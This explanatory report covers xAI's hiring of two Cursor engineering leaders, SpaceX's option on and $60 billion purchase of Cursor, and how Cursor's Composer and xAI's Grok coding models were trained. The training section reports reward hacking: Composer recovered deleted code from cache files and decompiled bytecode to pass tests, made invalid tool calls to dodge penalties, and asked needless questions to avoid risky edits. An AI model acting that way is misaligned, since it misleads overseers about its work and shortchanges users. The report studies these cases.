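Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg had worked together for years before they came to xAI. They founded Skiff, a privacy-focused document-sharing tool, with Ginsberg as chief technology officer. Skiff had 2.5 million users when Notion, which makes an app for notes and shared documents, bought it. Both men moved to Notion, where Milich led the email product, Notion Mail. They joined Cursor in June 2025. FinTech Weekly's *The Two Engineers Who Scaled Cursor to $2 Billion*, the fullest account of their careers, adds that both have computer science degrees from Stanford and that Ginsberg had earlier worked at Apple and at the venture capital firm Sequoia.

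Milich already had ties to both SpaceX and Cursor. Almost ten years earlier, he had interned at SpaceX, where he worked on the crew displays of Dragon 2, the capsule that carries astronauts. He had also met Michael Truell, now Cursor's chief executive, before Cursor existed. Both attended a camp for would-be founders, according to *The Cursor prehistory*, a memoir by Neo, Cursor's first investor.

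### Their titles and work at Cursor

Press reports describe the pair's jobs in several ways. The Information called them "senior leaders". Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026) used the same phrase and added that they were "part of the product engineering team". Shopifreaks' *xAI hires senior Cursor leaders to boost coding capabilities* (2026) called them "heads of product for engineering". FinTech Weekly was the most specific, reporting that both men had the title "Head of Engineering, Product" and shared responsibility for all of Cursor's product engineering.

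A head of product normally decides what a company should build and for whom, while a head of product engineering runs the team that builds it. FinTech Weekly doesn't give a source for the title, but engineering better describes at least Ginsberg's work, since he still wrote features himself.

One of those features was Debug Mode, which he built over a Thanksgiving holiday because he wanted it for himself. Cursor released it a few weeks later. In this mode, the agent first adds lines that record what the program does as it runs, asks the developer to trigger the bug again, and reads the records before proposing a fix. The same language model can do better work with this extra information. For the customers who couldn't log in because of a plus sign in their email address, the records could show which file had rejected the address, so the agent would have to guess less.

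FinTech Weekly's title gives the two men a lot of credit for Cursor's $2 billion in annualised revenue. They were there for only nine months, and Cursor had reached an estimated $100 million before they arrived. Still, most of the growth in dollars came while they ran product engineering, and xAI had nobody with comparable experience of a coding product that so many programmers paid for.

### The announcement of 12 March

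Milich and Ginsberg announced their move on X on 12 March 2026, each saying he was joining both SpaceX and xAI. Milich's post began with reusable rockets, humanoid robots and data centres in space, and then recalled his internship. Ginsberg wrote more about software, saying it was "changing fundamentally" and that people could increasingly shape the tools they used. Musk welcomed them both with the same message, which was about the future of space and didn't mention coding. In it he wrote of "mass drivers on the Moon", electric launchers for sending cargo off the surface.

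These public announcements are limited evidence of why the two men moved. Pay might have mattered, or a chance to own part of SpaceX before it went public. But Milich's old connection to the company makes his stated enthusiasm for rockets easier to believe.

Ginsberg's reason also fits Musk's earlier prediction that AI would bypass coding entirely by the end of 2026. FinTech Weekly sees no contradiction between that prediction and hiring two people known for a programmer's tool, because somebody has to build the software that would get AI to that point. That is fair, though an editor for professional programmers and a tool for people who never look at code may need quite different designs.

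About an hour and a half after welcoming Milich and Ginsberg, Musk posted his "not built right" remark about xAI. Four minutes later he replied to Baris Akis, an investor who was helping him recruit, in a thread that also tagged the two hires. "Thanks for helping build xAI", he wrote, adding that if he could go back in time, "you would be on the founding team". By "you" he probably meant Akis, since Milich and Ginsberg had only just announced that they were joining. The order of the posts links the "not built right" remark more closely to hiring than its wording alone does.

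The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge, said both men would report directly to Musk. Other outlets repeated this but don't seem to have confirmed it independently. It is plausible, given how personally involved Musk was in the coding effort that week. Reporting to Musk could get the pair quick decisions on staff and computing power, but it also left them exposed if results were slow, as Guodong Zhang, the head of Grok Code, had just found. No published account says that Milich and Ginsberg formally took over his job.

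### What they could change at xAI

Shopifreaks wrote that xAI had hired the pair to lead work on improving its models' programming abilities, and FinTech Weekly wrote of rebuilding those abilities "from the ground up". But the pair's experience was mainly in the product around a model. They could change a lot there, including which tools the agent has, when it stops to ask the user something, how it displays its edits, and which complaints engineers deal with first.

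Milich and Ginsberg could also set up a way to learn from users, which xAI badly needed. If programmers kept discarding Grok's edits near the end of long jobs, for example, a product team would look through those sessions for a common cause. If the harness was dropping the user's early instructions when it shortened the conversation, the team could fix that without changing the model. If the instructions were still in the prompt and Grok didn't follow them, Milich and Ginsberg would have to rely on the people who train the model, who could turn the cases into new training examples.

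Those others were in short supply. Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, was leaving xAI that month. The group that hires people to produce and check training data had a separate head, Diego Pasini. He was probably the Diego who had called data a bottleneck at the February all-hands. In June xAI replaced him with Jack Garabedian, a SpaceX executive since 2021 who had worked on the company's Starlink satellite internet service, including in Ukraine. Daily Tribune (2026) reports that Garabedian would manage hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects such as finance and science. If poor data was a main reason for Grok's weakness, as staff had told the Financial Times, then much of the work of fixing it was outside the new hires' speciality and probably outside their authority.

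The two hires also could not bring Cursor's data with them. They knew which measurements had been useful at Cursor and which features programmers liked, but Cursor owned the records of millions of developers at work, and xAI needed an agreement with Cursor to use them. Musk later said on X that Grok had improved significantly after training on "a lot" of Cursor data, according to Goel and Rollet's *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (2026).

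Cursor's experience also suggests that good product engineering has limits. On 5 January 2026, when Milich and Ginsberg were still there, Truell called an all-hands meeting, which one employee described as an "emergency", and announced that Cursor had to build its own AI model. Goel and Rollet report that the company relied heavily on Anthropic's models while Claude Code was drawing customers away. Cursor cancelled unnecessary meetings, warned staff that they might have to switch teams that week, and began comparing its prices with those of Claude Code and Codex.

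Part of the trouble was commercial. Cursor wanted more control over its prices, and it had seen Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI. So the emergency doesn't prove that Cursor's product was no longer good enough. It does mean that the company didn't feel safe without a strong model of its own, despite its popular editor and carefully tuned harness. xAI had roughly the opposite problem, with its own models and enormous computing power but little direct contact with programmers. Hiring Milich and Ginsberg was a sensible way to start addressing that, even if it didn't fix the model's weaknesses.

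### Rejected applicants and other recruits

Musk apologized to rejected applicants on 13 March, writing that xAI had declined many talented people "an offer or even an interview" over the past few years. He and Akis were going through the company's interview history to find the promising ones, Business Today reported.

The idea had practical advantages because these people had already wanted to work at xAI and the company had notes on many of them. Fortune described the supply of AI specialists as "extremely limited", so a list of willing ones was useful. But if xAI's interviewers had judged candidates badly, their notes were a poor guide to whom they had missed, and the company might have no notes on people who never got an interview. The best of the rejected candidates had probably also found good jobs elsewhere. xAI hasn't said how many joined.

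Several of the publicly named recruits had built coding tools. Aman Gottumukkala had founded Firebender, a coding assistant for Android developers that reportedly reached millions of dollars in revenue with a team of three. William Zeng, a former engineer at the games company Roblox, had co-founded Sweep, another coding-assistant start-up, and said he was joining xAI to work on autonomous engineering tools. Particle.news' *xAI Hires Firebender’s Aman Gottumukkala and Sweep Co‑Founder William Zeng* presented the two hires as a sign that xAI wanted agents that work inside a code editor. Their backgrounds made that a reasonable guess, but the agent xAI released in May ran in the terminal.

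Devendra Chaplot, an AI researcher hired in March, stayed about two months. His short stay illustrates a wider problem with the hiring drive, as xAI was losing people at least as fast as it could hire them. It had added nearly a dozen people by late March. More than 50 researchers and engineers left between February and May, including people who worked on coding tools, and at least 11 of them went to Meta, according to AI Directory's summary of reporting by The Information. The two counts cover different periods and don't measure ability, but the new recruits at best replaced part of what xAI had lost.

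### Their later roles

xAI released Grok Build, its terminal agent, about two months after Milich and Ginsberg announced their move. They very likely worked on it, since they knew how to make this kind of product, but neither xAI nor the press seems to have said what they contributed. Some of the work may well have begun before they arrived, because two months is a short time to design and release a new agent.

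The public record also doesn't show what positions Milich and Ginsberg held after the summer. When SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, Cursor's team announced that it would join xAI to work on Grok (Banks, 2026). Cursor had about 700 employees by June, so Milich and Ginsberg, if both were still at xAI, were now a very small part of the coding experience available to Musk. Truell, their former boss, had joined the same company. They may have kept their direct line to Musk, rejoined their old colleagues or taken on something else.

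### Whether the hires were a first step towards buying Cursor

In hindsight, the hires can easily be seen as the first step in SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. On 21 April, 40 days after Milich and Ginsberg announced their move, SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor. By then, Musk had two people working for him who knew Cursor's product and staff from having worked there, and Milich had known Truell for years.

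Cursor's fundraising that spring, however, suggests that it had not yet settled on a sale in March. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor had been in talks to raise $2 billion from investors, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it dropped the round because of the SpaceX deal. If Cursor had already decided to sell, it would have had little reason to seek that money, except perhaps to strengthen its bargaining position. Moneywise, drawing on TechCrunch, also says the deal came together quickly.

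Goel and Rollet found that the announcement surprised many Cursor employees, because Truell had talked about building the company for the long term. This is weaker evidence, since chief executives rarely tell their staff about a sale in advance. Ali Partovi, who runs Neo, described Truell as one of the founders who tend to resist selling, though Partovi had no inside knowledge of the deal.

Hiring away two of Cursor's engineering leaders would also have been a strange first step toward buying the company. It risks annoying the chief executive and weakens the business, and a buyer who waits gets the same people with the purchase. Musk could have wanted them at once, given his mid-year deadline, but a simpler explanation fits the dates just as well. Cursor had decided in January that it needed its own model, but it lacked the chips to train one at the top level, while SpaceX had chips and a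 weak coding product. By mid-April, Business Insider was reporting that SpaceX planned to give Cursor tens of thousands of processors to train its next model.

Based on the dated evidence, Musk probably hired Milich and Ginsberg for their own sake and turned to Cursor as a whole some weeks later, although he and Truell may have talked privately before 12 March. The two hires may have made it easier for Musk to turn to Cursor by telling him what the company was good at, but neither side has said so.

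## SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX and Cursor signed a confidentiality agreement on 6 April 2026, 25 days after Milich and Ginsberg announced their move to xAI. Companies usually sign one before sharing private information with each other, so serious talks had probably begun by then. On 19 April they signed two larger contracts. One, the Compute Agreement, covered computing power and work that Cursor would do for SpaceX, and the other gave SpaceX an exclusive option to buy Cursor. The signing dates come from SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), the securities filing in which it published its merger agreement with Cursor that June.

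By mid-April, the press had reported that Cursor would get tens of thousands of xAI's processors, but not that SpaceX had an option to buy the company. SpaceX announced the option on X on 21 April. It could buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or pay $10 billion for the work the two companies would do together. The terms of the Compute Agreement are still secret, as Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* points out, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor paid for the processors, or how much.

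### How the option worked

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The holder normally pays for that right upfront and loses the money if it never uses the option. SpaceX instead promised to pay $10 billion only if it did not buy Cursor.

SpaceX was more likely to buy Cursor than the word "option" suggests, because walking away would cost $10 billion and buying would cost only $50 billion more. Buying was therefore the better choice if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion to SpaceX, even though the full price was $60 billion. If Cursor was worth $52 billion, for example, SpaceX would lose $8 billion by buying and $10 billion by walking away. (This leaves out the value of the joint work, some of which SpaceX would keep in either case.) Fortune (2026) called the acquisition "highly likely" in early June because cancelling was so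 expensive.

Under the June merger agreement, SpaceX would owe $10 billion if Cursor ended the deal because SpaceX had broken its terms or failed to complete the purchase, unless Cursor had seriously breached the Compute Agreement. SpaceX would owe $4 billion if antitrust law stopped the merger. In each case, the companies would treat 15% of the sum as a termination fee and 85% as delayed payment for Cursor's services. That explains why Fortune (2026), reviewing SpaceX's prospectus in May, found a termination fee of only $1.5 billion, 15% of the $10 billion.

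Cursor had no right to refuse if SpaceX exercised its option. Its board approved the sale before the option agreement took effect, and Cursor promised to seek consent from its main shareholders, who could then require the others to sell. The June agreement also barred Cursor from discussing a sale with anyone else.

PitchBook analyst Franco Granda predicted in *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), published two days after the announcement, that SpaceX would buy Cursor if Cursor managed to train a leading coding model on xAI's computers, and would otherwise pay the $10 billion instead. SpaceX used the option within eight weeks, which is very little time to train a new model and find out whether programmers prefer it. SpaceX probably relied on early results or had other reasons to buy.

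### What each side gained

SpaceX gained a product that more than a million people used every day, according to Granda. It also gained records of how those people worked, which xAI had lacked. Granda says SpaceX was paying for Cursor's own coding model, its user data and its access to customers. Access to customers may have been the hardest of these to get another way, because xAI had already spent months trying to win businesses over to Grok.

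Cursor was short of computing power, and the sale gave it access to more than it could have bought for itself. Fortune found in the prospectus that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash and $3.1 billion in total assets at the end of its financial year. That was a lot for a software company, but xAI had spent about $13 billion on chips and data centres in 2025 alone. When the sale closed, Cursor announced that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (the processors that train and run AI models) and could now build models that were both stronger and cheaper to run (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). A company can be expected to praise its new owner in such an announcement.

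A strong model of its own would also make Cursor less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI. In the short run, though, the sale made that dependence riskier, because both suppliers would now be selling to a company that belonged to Musk. The merger agreement let SpaceX refuse to complete the purchase if Cursor's business suffered serious and lasting harm, but not if the harm came from the deal's effect on Cursor's relations with "business or model partners". SpaceX would therefore have had to complete the purchase even if Anthropic had cut Cursor off because Musk was buying it. OpenAI did announce in August that it would stop supplying Cursor, but it reversed that decision in December.

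Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025. SpaceX's price was slightly more than double that, which gave Cursor's shareholders a large gain on paper.

### From the stock market listing to the closing

SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June at $135 each, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. On 16 June it signed the merger agreement with Cursor. SpaceX had formally exercised its option shortly before, though the filing doesn't give the exact day. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* presented the purchase as a way to help Grok catch up in coding.

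Waiting until after the listing meant that SpaceX's shares would have a market price, so Cursor's owners would not have to rely on an estimate of their value. Granda suggested another motive, that the vague timing would let SpaceX leave Cursor's details out of its prospectus. He was at least partly wrong, because the prospectus included figures from Cursor's balance sheet.

The deal still needed antitrust clearance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the authorities and then wait before completing it. The merger agreement made the end of that waiting period a condition of closing, along with clearance in several other jurisdictions that the companies did not name publicly. They allowed 270 days for the process, with two possible 90-day extensions if antitrust questions were still open.

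The regulatory clearances took only 59 days. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) appeared on 13 August, and the merger took effect the next day. Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* reports that the clearances came on schedule. That speed suggests the authorities saw no serious threat to competition. xAI had so few coding customers that the merger hardly reduced the number of strong competitors. However, it gave one model supplier ownership of Cursor, which also sold access to its rivals' models.

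Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* that a SpaceX subsidiary called X67 merged into Cursor, which survived as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. This arrangement is common because the acquired company continues to exist, so its contracts with customers and suppliers usually stay in its name.

### What SpaceX paid

SpaceX paid in its own shares. The agreement valued Cursor at $60 billion and left the number of shares to be set at closing, based on SpaceX's average price over the previous seven trading days. That would be about 444 million shares at the listing price of $135, or about 479 million at $125.33, the closing price on 4 August according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). A fall in SpaceX's share price before closing therefore cost Cursor's owners nothing, but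 it left SpaceX's existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

At closing, SpaceX issued 389,289,254 shares in exchange for Cursor's common and preferred stock. Dividing $60 billion by that number gives about $154 a share, well above the early August price. This figure is higher than the price SpaceX used because the $60 billion also covered stock options and similar awards held by Cursor's employees, most of which are not among the 389 million shares. If the seven-day average was near $125, the 389 million shares were worth about $49 billion and the employees' awards accounted for the other $11 billion or so.

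Including those awards, Cursor's owners and staff received around 3.5% of SpaceX. The companies intended the exchange to qualify as a reorganisation under US tax law, which generally lets sellers put off paying tax until they sell the shares they receive. The sellers had to keep their new shares for a lock-up period, so they too were exposed to changes in SpaceX's share price after closing.

The price looks less extraordinary beside Cursor's earlier valuations. The table compares each valuation with Cursor's annualised revenue at about the same time. The 2024 revenue figure comes from Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, and the November 2025 figure is inferred from Cursor's revenue doubling to $2 billion in the three months to March.

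| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $2.5 billion (investors' offers) | $65 million | 38 |
| June 2025 | $9.9 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| November 2025 | $29.3 billion | About $1 billion | 29 |
| April 2026 | $50 billion (planned funding round) | $2 billion (latest published figure) | 25 |
| June 2026 | $60 billion (SpaceX's price) | $3 billion | 20 |

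Using the $2 billion figure, Granda calculated in April that SpaceX would be paying 30 times Cursor's revenue. In May, Bloomberg reported revenue of $3 billion, which lowers the multiple to 20. SpaceX had fixed its price in April, so it benefited from any growth after that.

Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue between the closing and 30 September, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克出手整合AI编程业务* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites SpaceX's filing. Over those 48 days, Cursor averaged about $12.7 million a day, and at that rate it would bring in roughly $4.6 billion a year. SpaceX paid 13 times this annualized revenue.

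The $4.6 billion annual rate comes from multiplying seven weeks of revenue by nearly eight, so one unusually large contract could distort it. The $608 million is also revenue under accounting rules, while the $3 billion was a sales rate that Cursor may have calculated differently, so the growth of about half since May is only approximate. If sales were rising during those weeks, the pace at the end of September was higher than $4.6 billion, but the figure may not yet reflect the loss of customers who disliked the new owner and were waiting for their contracts to run out. SpaceX's figure also doesn't show how much was left after Cursor paid other companies for many of the models its customers use.

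Even with those limits, Cursor was a very large addition to SpaceX's AI business. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the division had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter, before Cursor joined it, and that $1.6 billion of that came from new cloud contracts. The rest of the division, including Grok and X, therefore brought in about $960 million. After the deal closed, Cursor's revenue was running at nearly $1.2 billion a quarter.

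### Whether the price was too high

The strategic case for the purchase is what Sacra calls vertical integration, meaning that one company owns every stage of making a product. SpaceX cut the cost of reaching orbit by building most of its rockets itself, and Sacra expects it to take the same approach in AI, from chips through model training to the tool the programmer uses. The comparison partly holds, because Cursor could avoid paying a competitor for every request that a model from its own group handles well. But Cursor saves nothing if programmers insist on Claude, and they notice which model they are using, while rocket customers mostly care whether the satellite reaches orbit.

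Granda probably made the best argument that SpaceX had to buy Cursor, although he meant it as a criticism. If xAI's own abilities had been competitive, he wrote, SpaceX would not have needed to pay between $10 billion and $60 billion for outsiders to train coding models on its computers. He called the deal a "clear admission" that xAI was well behind. Events at xAI support him. By April, most of the senior people who had worked on Grok's coding had left, and Musk's mid-year deadline was about ten weeks away. Building a popular coding product from nothing would have taken much longer than that, even if xAI had kept its staff.

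Granda objected less to the multiple, which he called "rich but not irrational", than to putting still more money into xAI. He thought SpaceX might do better to spend its capital on its Starship rocket and Starlink internet service, which already had momentum. The final terms weaken that point, because SpaceX bought Cursor without spending cash that could have gone into rockets. It also had about $100 billion in cash in early August, according to Fortune (2026). However, the purchase left SpaceX's shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

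Granda also warned that SpaceX could damage Cursor. He considered users' free choice of models Cursor's strongest protection against competitors. If SpaceX pushed them towards Grok, the users who made Cursor valuable might leave. That is the most serious risk in the deal, because Cursor's data and revenue both depend on programmers continuing to use it.

Morningstar's *SpaceX*, an analysis of the share issue, was milder, judging the purchase "more or less value-neutral" and expecting better products and more revenue from businesses to roughly offset the cost of the new shares. Morningstar lowered its fair value estimate for SpaceX from $63 a share to $62, but raised the estimate in its most optimistic scenario from $154 to $169.

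Morningstar also thought SpaceX's stock was heavily overvalued, which would mean that SpaceX got a discount by paying for Cursor in shares. If Morningstar's estimate of $62 a share was right and SpaceX issued the shares at around $125, it gave up only about $30 billion in value, close to Cursor's November valuation. In that case, Cursor's shareholders were most at risk of a bad bargain. If the market price was right, SpaceX paid the full $60 billion, and justifying that price depends on Cursor continuing to grow quickly or on its data making Grok much better.

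SpaceX paid a high but not absurd price. Cursor's growth had brought the multiple down considerably by September, and other investors had been ready to value the company at $50 billion without help from xAI's computers. Whether SpaceX needed to own Cursor is less clear. The $10 billion alternative would have given it some of the joint work for much less, but not the customers, the staff or lasting control of the data.

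### The new management

Michael Truell remained Cursor's chief executive after the sale and also became chief product officer of xAI. His new role covered much more than the coding tool, though a chief product officer does not usually run model training. Truell had relevant experience because in January he had turned Cursor towards building its own model.

Michael Nicolls became xAI's president on 10 April, nine days before SpaceX signed the option. He came from Starlink, where he was a senior vice-president. xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left in the same reorganisation. In May Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceX's AI division. Truell joined a management team that was only a few months old and included none of Musk's co-founders.

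Cursor kept some of its own leaders under Truell. Sualeh Asif, a co-founder, was chief product officer, and Jordan Topoleski was chief operating officer. Another co-founder, Arvid Lunnemark, had left in October 2025, well before the talks with SpaceX.

SpaceX also took steps to keep Cursor's staff. Before the companies signed the merger agreement, certain Cursor employees who owned shares accepted what the filing calls "revest agreements". Under a typical revest agreement, employees lose some of the shares they already own if they leave too early. Benzinga took the agreements as a sign that SpaceX wanted the engineers as much as the software. The agreements give employees a strong reason not to resign, which mattered after so many departures from xAI, but they are less useful against Musk's habit of dismissing people whose results disappoint him.

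## Data, computing power and training for Grok's coding models

Before SpaceX signed its option in April 2026, Cursor had spent months training its own coding models inside a product that programmers used all day. It released the first, Composer 1, on 29 October 2025 (Willison, *Composer*, 2025) and two more by March 2026. xAI has published much less than Cursor about its methods, so the clearest account of how a company trains a model for this kind of work is the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

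### How a model learns to fix bugs

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text and code, and after each batch the training software shifts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. This teaches the model programming languages, common libraries and standard solutions. Debugging, such as finding out why a customer can't log in, is a different skill from continuing a file.

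Cursor avoided the most expensive part of pretraining by starting from an existing model and training it further, mostly on code. To test whether the extra pretraining helped, its researchers varied the amount given to three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, then gave all three the same later training. The copies that predicted code better also did better at the coding tasks that followed.

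Those tasks are used in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model works on a problem in a copy of a real project, using the tools it will have in the finished product, and receives a reward based on the result. Tests make this practical because a computer can run them thousands of times without a person reading the code.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the login bug described earlier. Two fix both copies of the faulty rule, pass the tests and receive a reward of 1. The other six fix only one copy and receive 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the failed ones 0.25 below. The training software makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely, and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. After many such tasks, the model should search for a second copy more often.

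Some training methods also divide the differences by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Cursor left this step out. If all eight attempts are correct and differ only slightly in style, the division turns those slight differences into large ones.

A model learns nothing more from a task once all its attempts pass the tests, so Cursor needs harder tasks as its models improve. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, it used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of "feature deletion", in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model in training has to write it again. The program's original tests check the result.

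Models can also earn these rewards by cheating. In one of the deletion tasks, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, but a reward for passing tests would have encouraged the model to look for more leftovers.

Another problem with long tasks is that one mistake among hundreds of tool calls, such as requesting a tool that doesn't exist, barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint where such an error occurred, for example a list of the available tools, and measured how the hint changed the model's next choice. It then trained the model to make that better choice without the hint.

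Once a model is released, Cursor's customers provide another source of rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current model, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks that the new version hasn't got worse, and releases it. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but Cursor could repeat the process several times a day.

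This method can also reward cheating. At first, Cursor discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor changed the rewards in both cases. Users' approval is also an imperfect measure of code quality, since a programmer may keep code with a bug nobody has noticed yet.

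### What a real session contains

Cursor's internal benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' work with coding agents. One task illustrates what public code leaves out. A developer complains in a few hurried lines that a program that tries an operation up to three times reported "failed after 3 attempts", even though the second and third attempts succeeded. The developer links to the relevant code and asks the agent to look at the logs.

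The cause is a bug in esbuild, a tool that translates newer code into an older form. The translated program doesn't clear the error from a failed attempt before the next attempt, so it reports the old error even after a success. The source code looks correct, and the warnings in the logs come from unrelated services.

A public codebase might preserve only the fix, perhaps a one-line change that works around the esbuild bug. A model trained on that line could learn the workaround, but it would learn much less about how to trace the developer's complaint to the bug or rule out the warnings in the logs as the cause. A full record of the session could show the agent's whole search, including the files it opened. Public bug reports contain some of this, since people discuss causes in the comments, but they usually leave out most of the steps.

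Real requests also tend to be shorter and require more work. The median CursorBench task has a description of 390 characters and a solution that changes 181 lines. The public benchmarks in Cursor's comparison have median descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters and solutions of 7 to 10 lines. Cursor's engineers aren't typical programmers, and the company chose the tasks itself, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

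### Composer 2 and Kimi

When Cursor announced Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model was based on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K2.5 in January as an open-weight model, which anyone could download. Users on X discovered the connection within a week.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then confirmed that Cursor had built its model on Kimi, but said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the company had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which also ran part of Cursor's training infrastructure. Cursor's technical report names Kimi and explains that the company chose it after testing candidates for coding knowledge, among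 other things, and considering how efficiently they ran.

Much of Composer 2's general knowledge came from its base model, Kimi K2.5, and Cursor would have needed far more computing power to build an equivalent from scratch. Robinson's figure therefore doesn't mean that Kimi contributed only a quarter of Composer 2's ability. But Cursor's own training clearly made a difference, as Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5.

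On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness but 73.0% in Moonshot's own report, so the size of the gain depends on which Kimi figure is used. Cursor's training seems to have helped most with the kind of work its own engineers do, although Cursor also designed the benchmark that showed the largest improvement.

Composer 2.5 used the same base. Build Fast with AI (2026) reads Cursor's chart as showing that 15% of the computing power went into Kimi and 85% into Cursor's own training. If Robinson's figure and the chart were calculated in the same way, Cursor used about two-thirds more computing power in total for Composer 2.5 than for the previous model.

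SpaceX bought practical skills along with these models. Reinforcement learning for coding needs a separate virtual computer for each attempt, and Cursor had built a system in which each cluster could start more than 500 a second. Cursor also trained Composer with a copy of the software behind its product, so the model practised with nearly the same tools customers would use. xAI had pretrained very large models from scratch several times, and Cursor had much less experience of this.

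### Grok 4.5 and its successors

When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it said it was already training a much larger model from scratch with xAI, using ten times as much total computing power. The companies planned to train it on Colossus 2, near Memphis, Tennessee, which Cursor described as equivalent to a million H100 chips.

On 25 May, Musk announced in a post that a model called V9-Medium had finished training. It had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model Grok ran on at the time, according to Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium* (2026). In the post, which Backlist reproduces, he wrote that Cursor's data was added during "supplementary training" and promised more. V9-Medium was very probably the base of Grok 4.5, which xAI released on 8 July.

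Judging by the dates, Cursor's data appears to have come in late in training. SpaceX and Cursor had signed their Compute Agreement only 36 days before Musk's post, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining data. The card describes the Cursor material as "supplemental training". Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes joint training on "trillions of tokens" of the company's data, a very large amount for a late stage. Still, xAI had probably planned most of the pretraining before it had access to that data.

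xAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, as Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) reported. For reinforcement learning, the companies wanted problems that even the leading models failed to solve. Engineers described each problem and how to check a solution, and groups of AI agents then built and tested the practice environment. Cursor claims that some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

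Grok 4.5's training data covered science, research papers and office work as well as software engineering, while Composer specialized in software engineering. In a Sequoia Capital podcast, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks argued that a model's weights have limited capacity, so a company can gain by devoting all of it to software engineering. Grok 4.5 was three times as large as its predecessor, so it had more room for other subjects, and xAI wanted to sell it to more than programmers.

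Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August with the same base. According to xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the model had a longer period of supplemental training, and Grok 4.5 rewrote the worked examples that the new model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, had a larger base. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer run of reinforcement learning, with more emphasis on tasks that take many hours.

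Grok 4.8 took longer, and Musk said that a rewrite of xAI's software was one reason for the delay. The model entered reinforcement learning on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI had replaced two widely used software packages, JAX and SGLang, with its own systems in C and C++. The company had also revised the worked examples again, eight months after staff complained about the training data.

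### The privacy of Cursor's data

xAI calls the Cursor material "anonymized Cursor workflow data". The phrase appears in the Grok 4.5 model card and in the *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which xAI published in August in the format the EU uses for such disclosures. The summary doesn't explain how anyone anonymised the data, whether it included customers' source code, or which customers it came from. It also doesn't mention Cursor's privacy mode, a setting meant to keep users' code out of training.

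These gaps matter because removing a programmer's name from a session doesn't hide a company's trade secrets if the company's code is still there. In the summary, xAI promises to respect privacy settings and opt-outs when it trains on people's interactions with Grok, but it gives no separate terms for Cursor users. Cursor was still an independent company when Grok 4.5 was in training, so its data presumably reached xAI under the secret terms of the Compute Agreement.

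xAI's disclosures had been poor before the partnership as well. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing which of its products supplied user data for training. By naming Cursor, xAI at least identified one important source.

Cursor also admitted that the training data for Grok 4.5 accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor has since removed the code from the data for future models. Nothing suggests that customers' private code got in the same way, but the filters missed code that Cursor's engineers should have recognised easily.

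### Distillation and other companies' records

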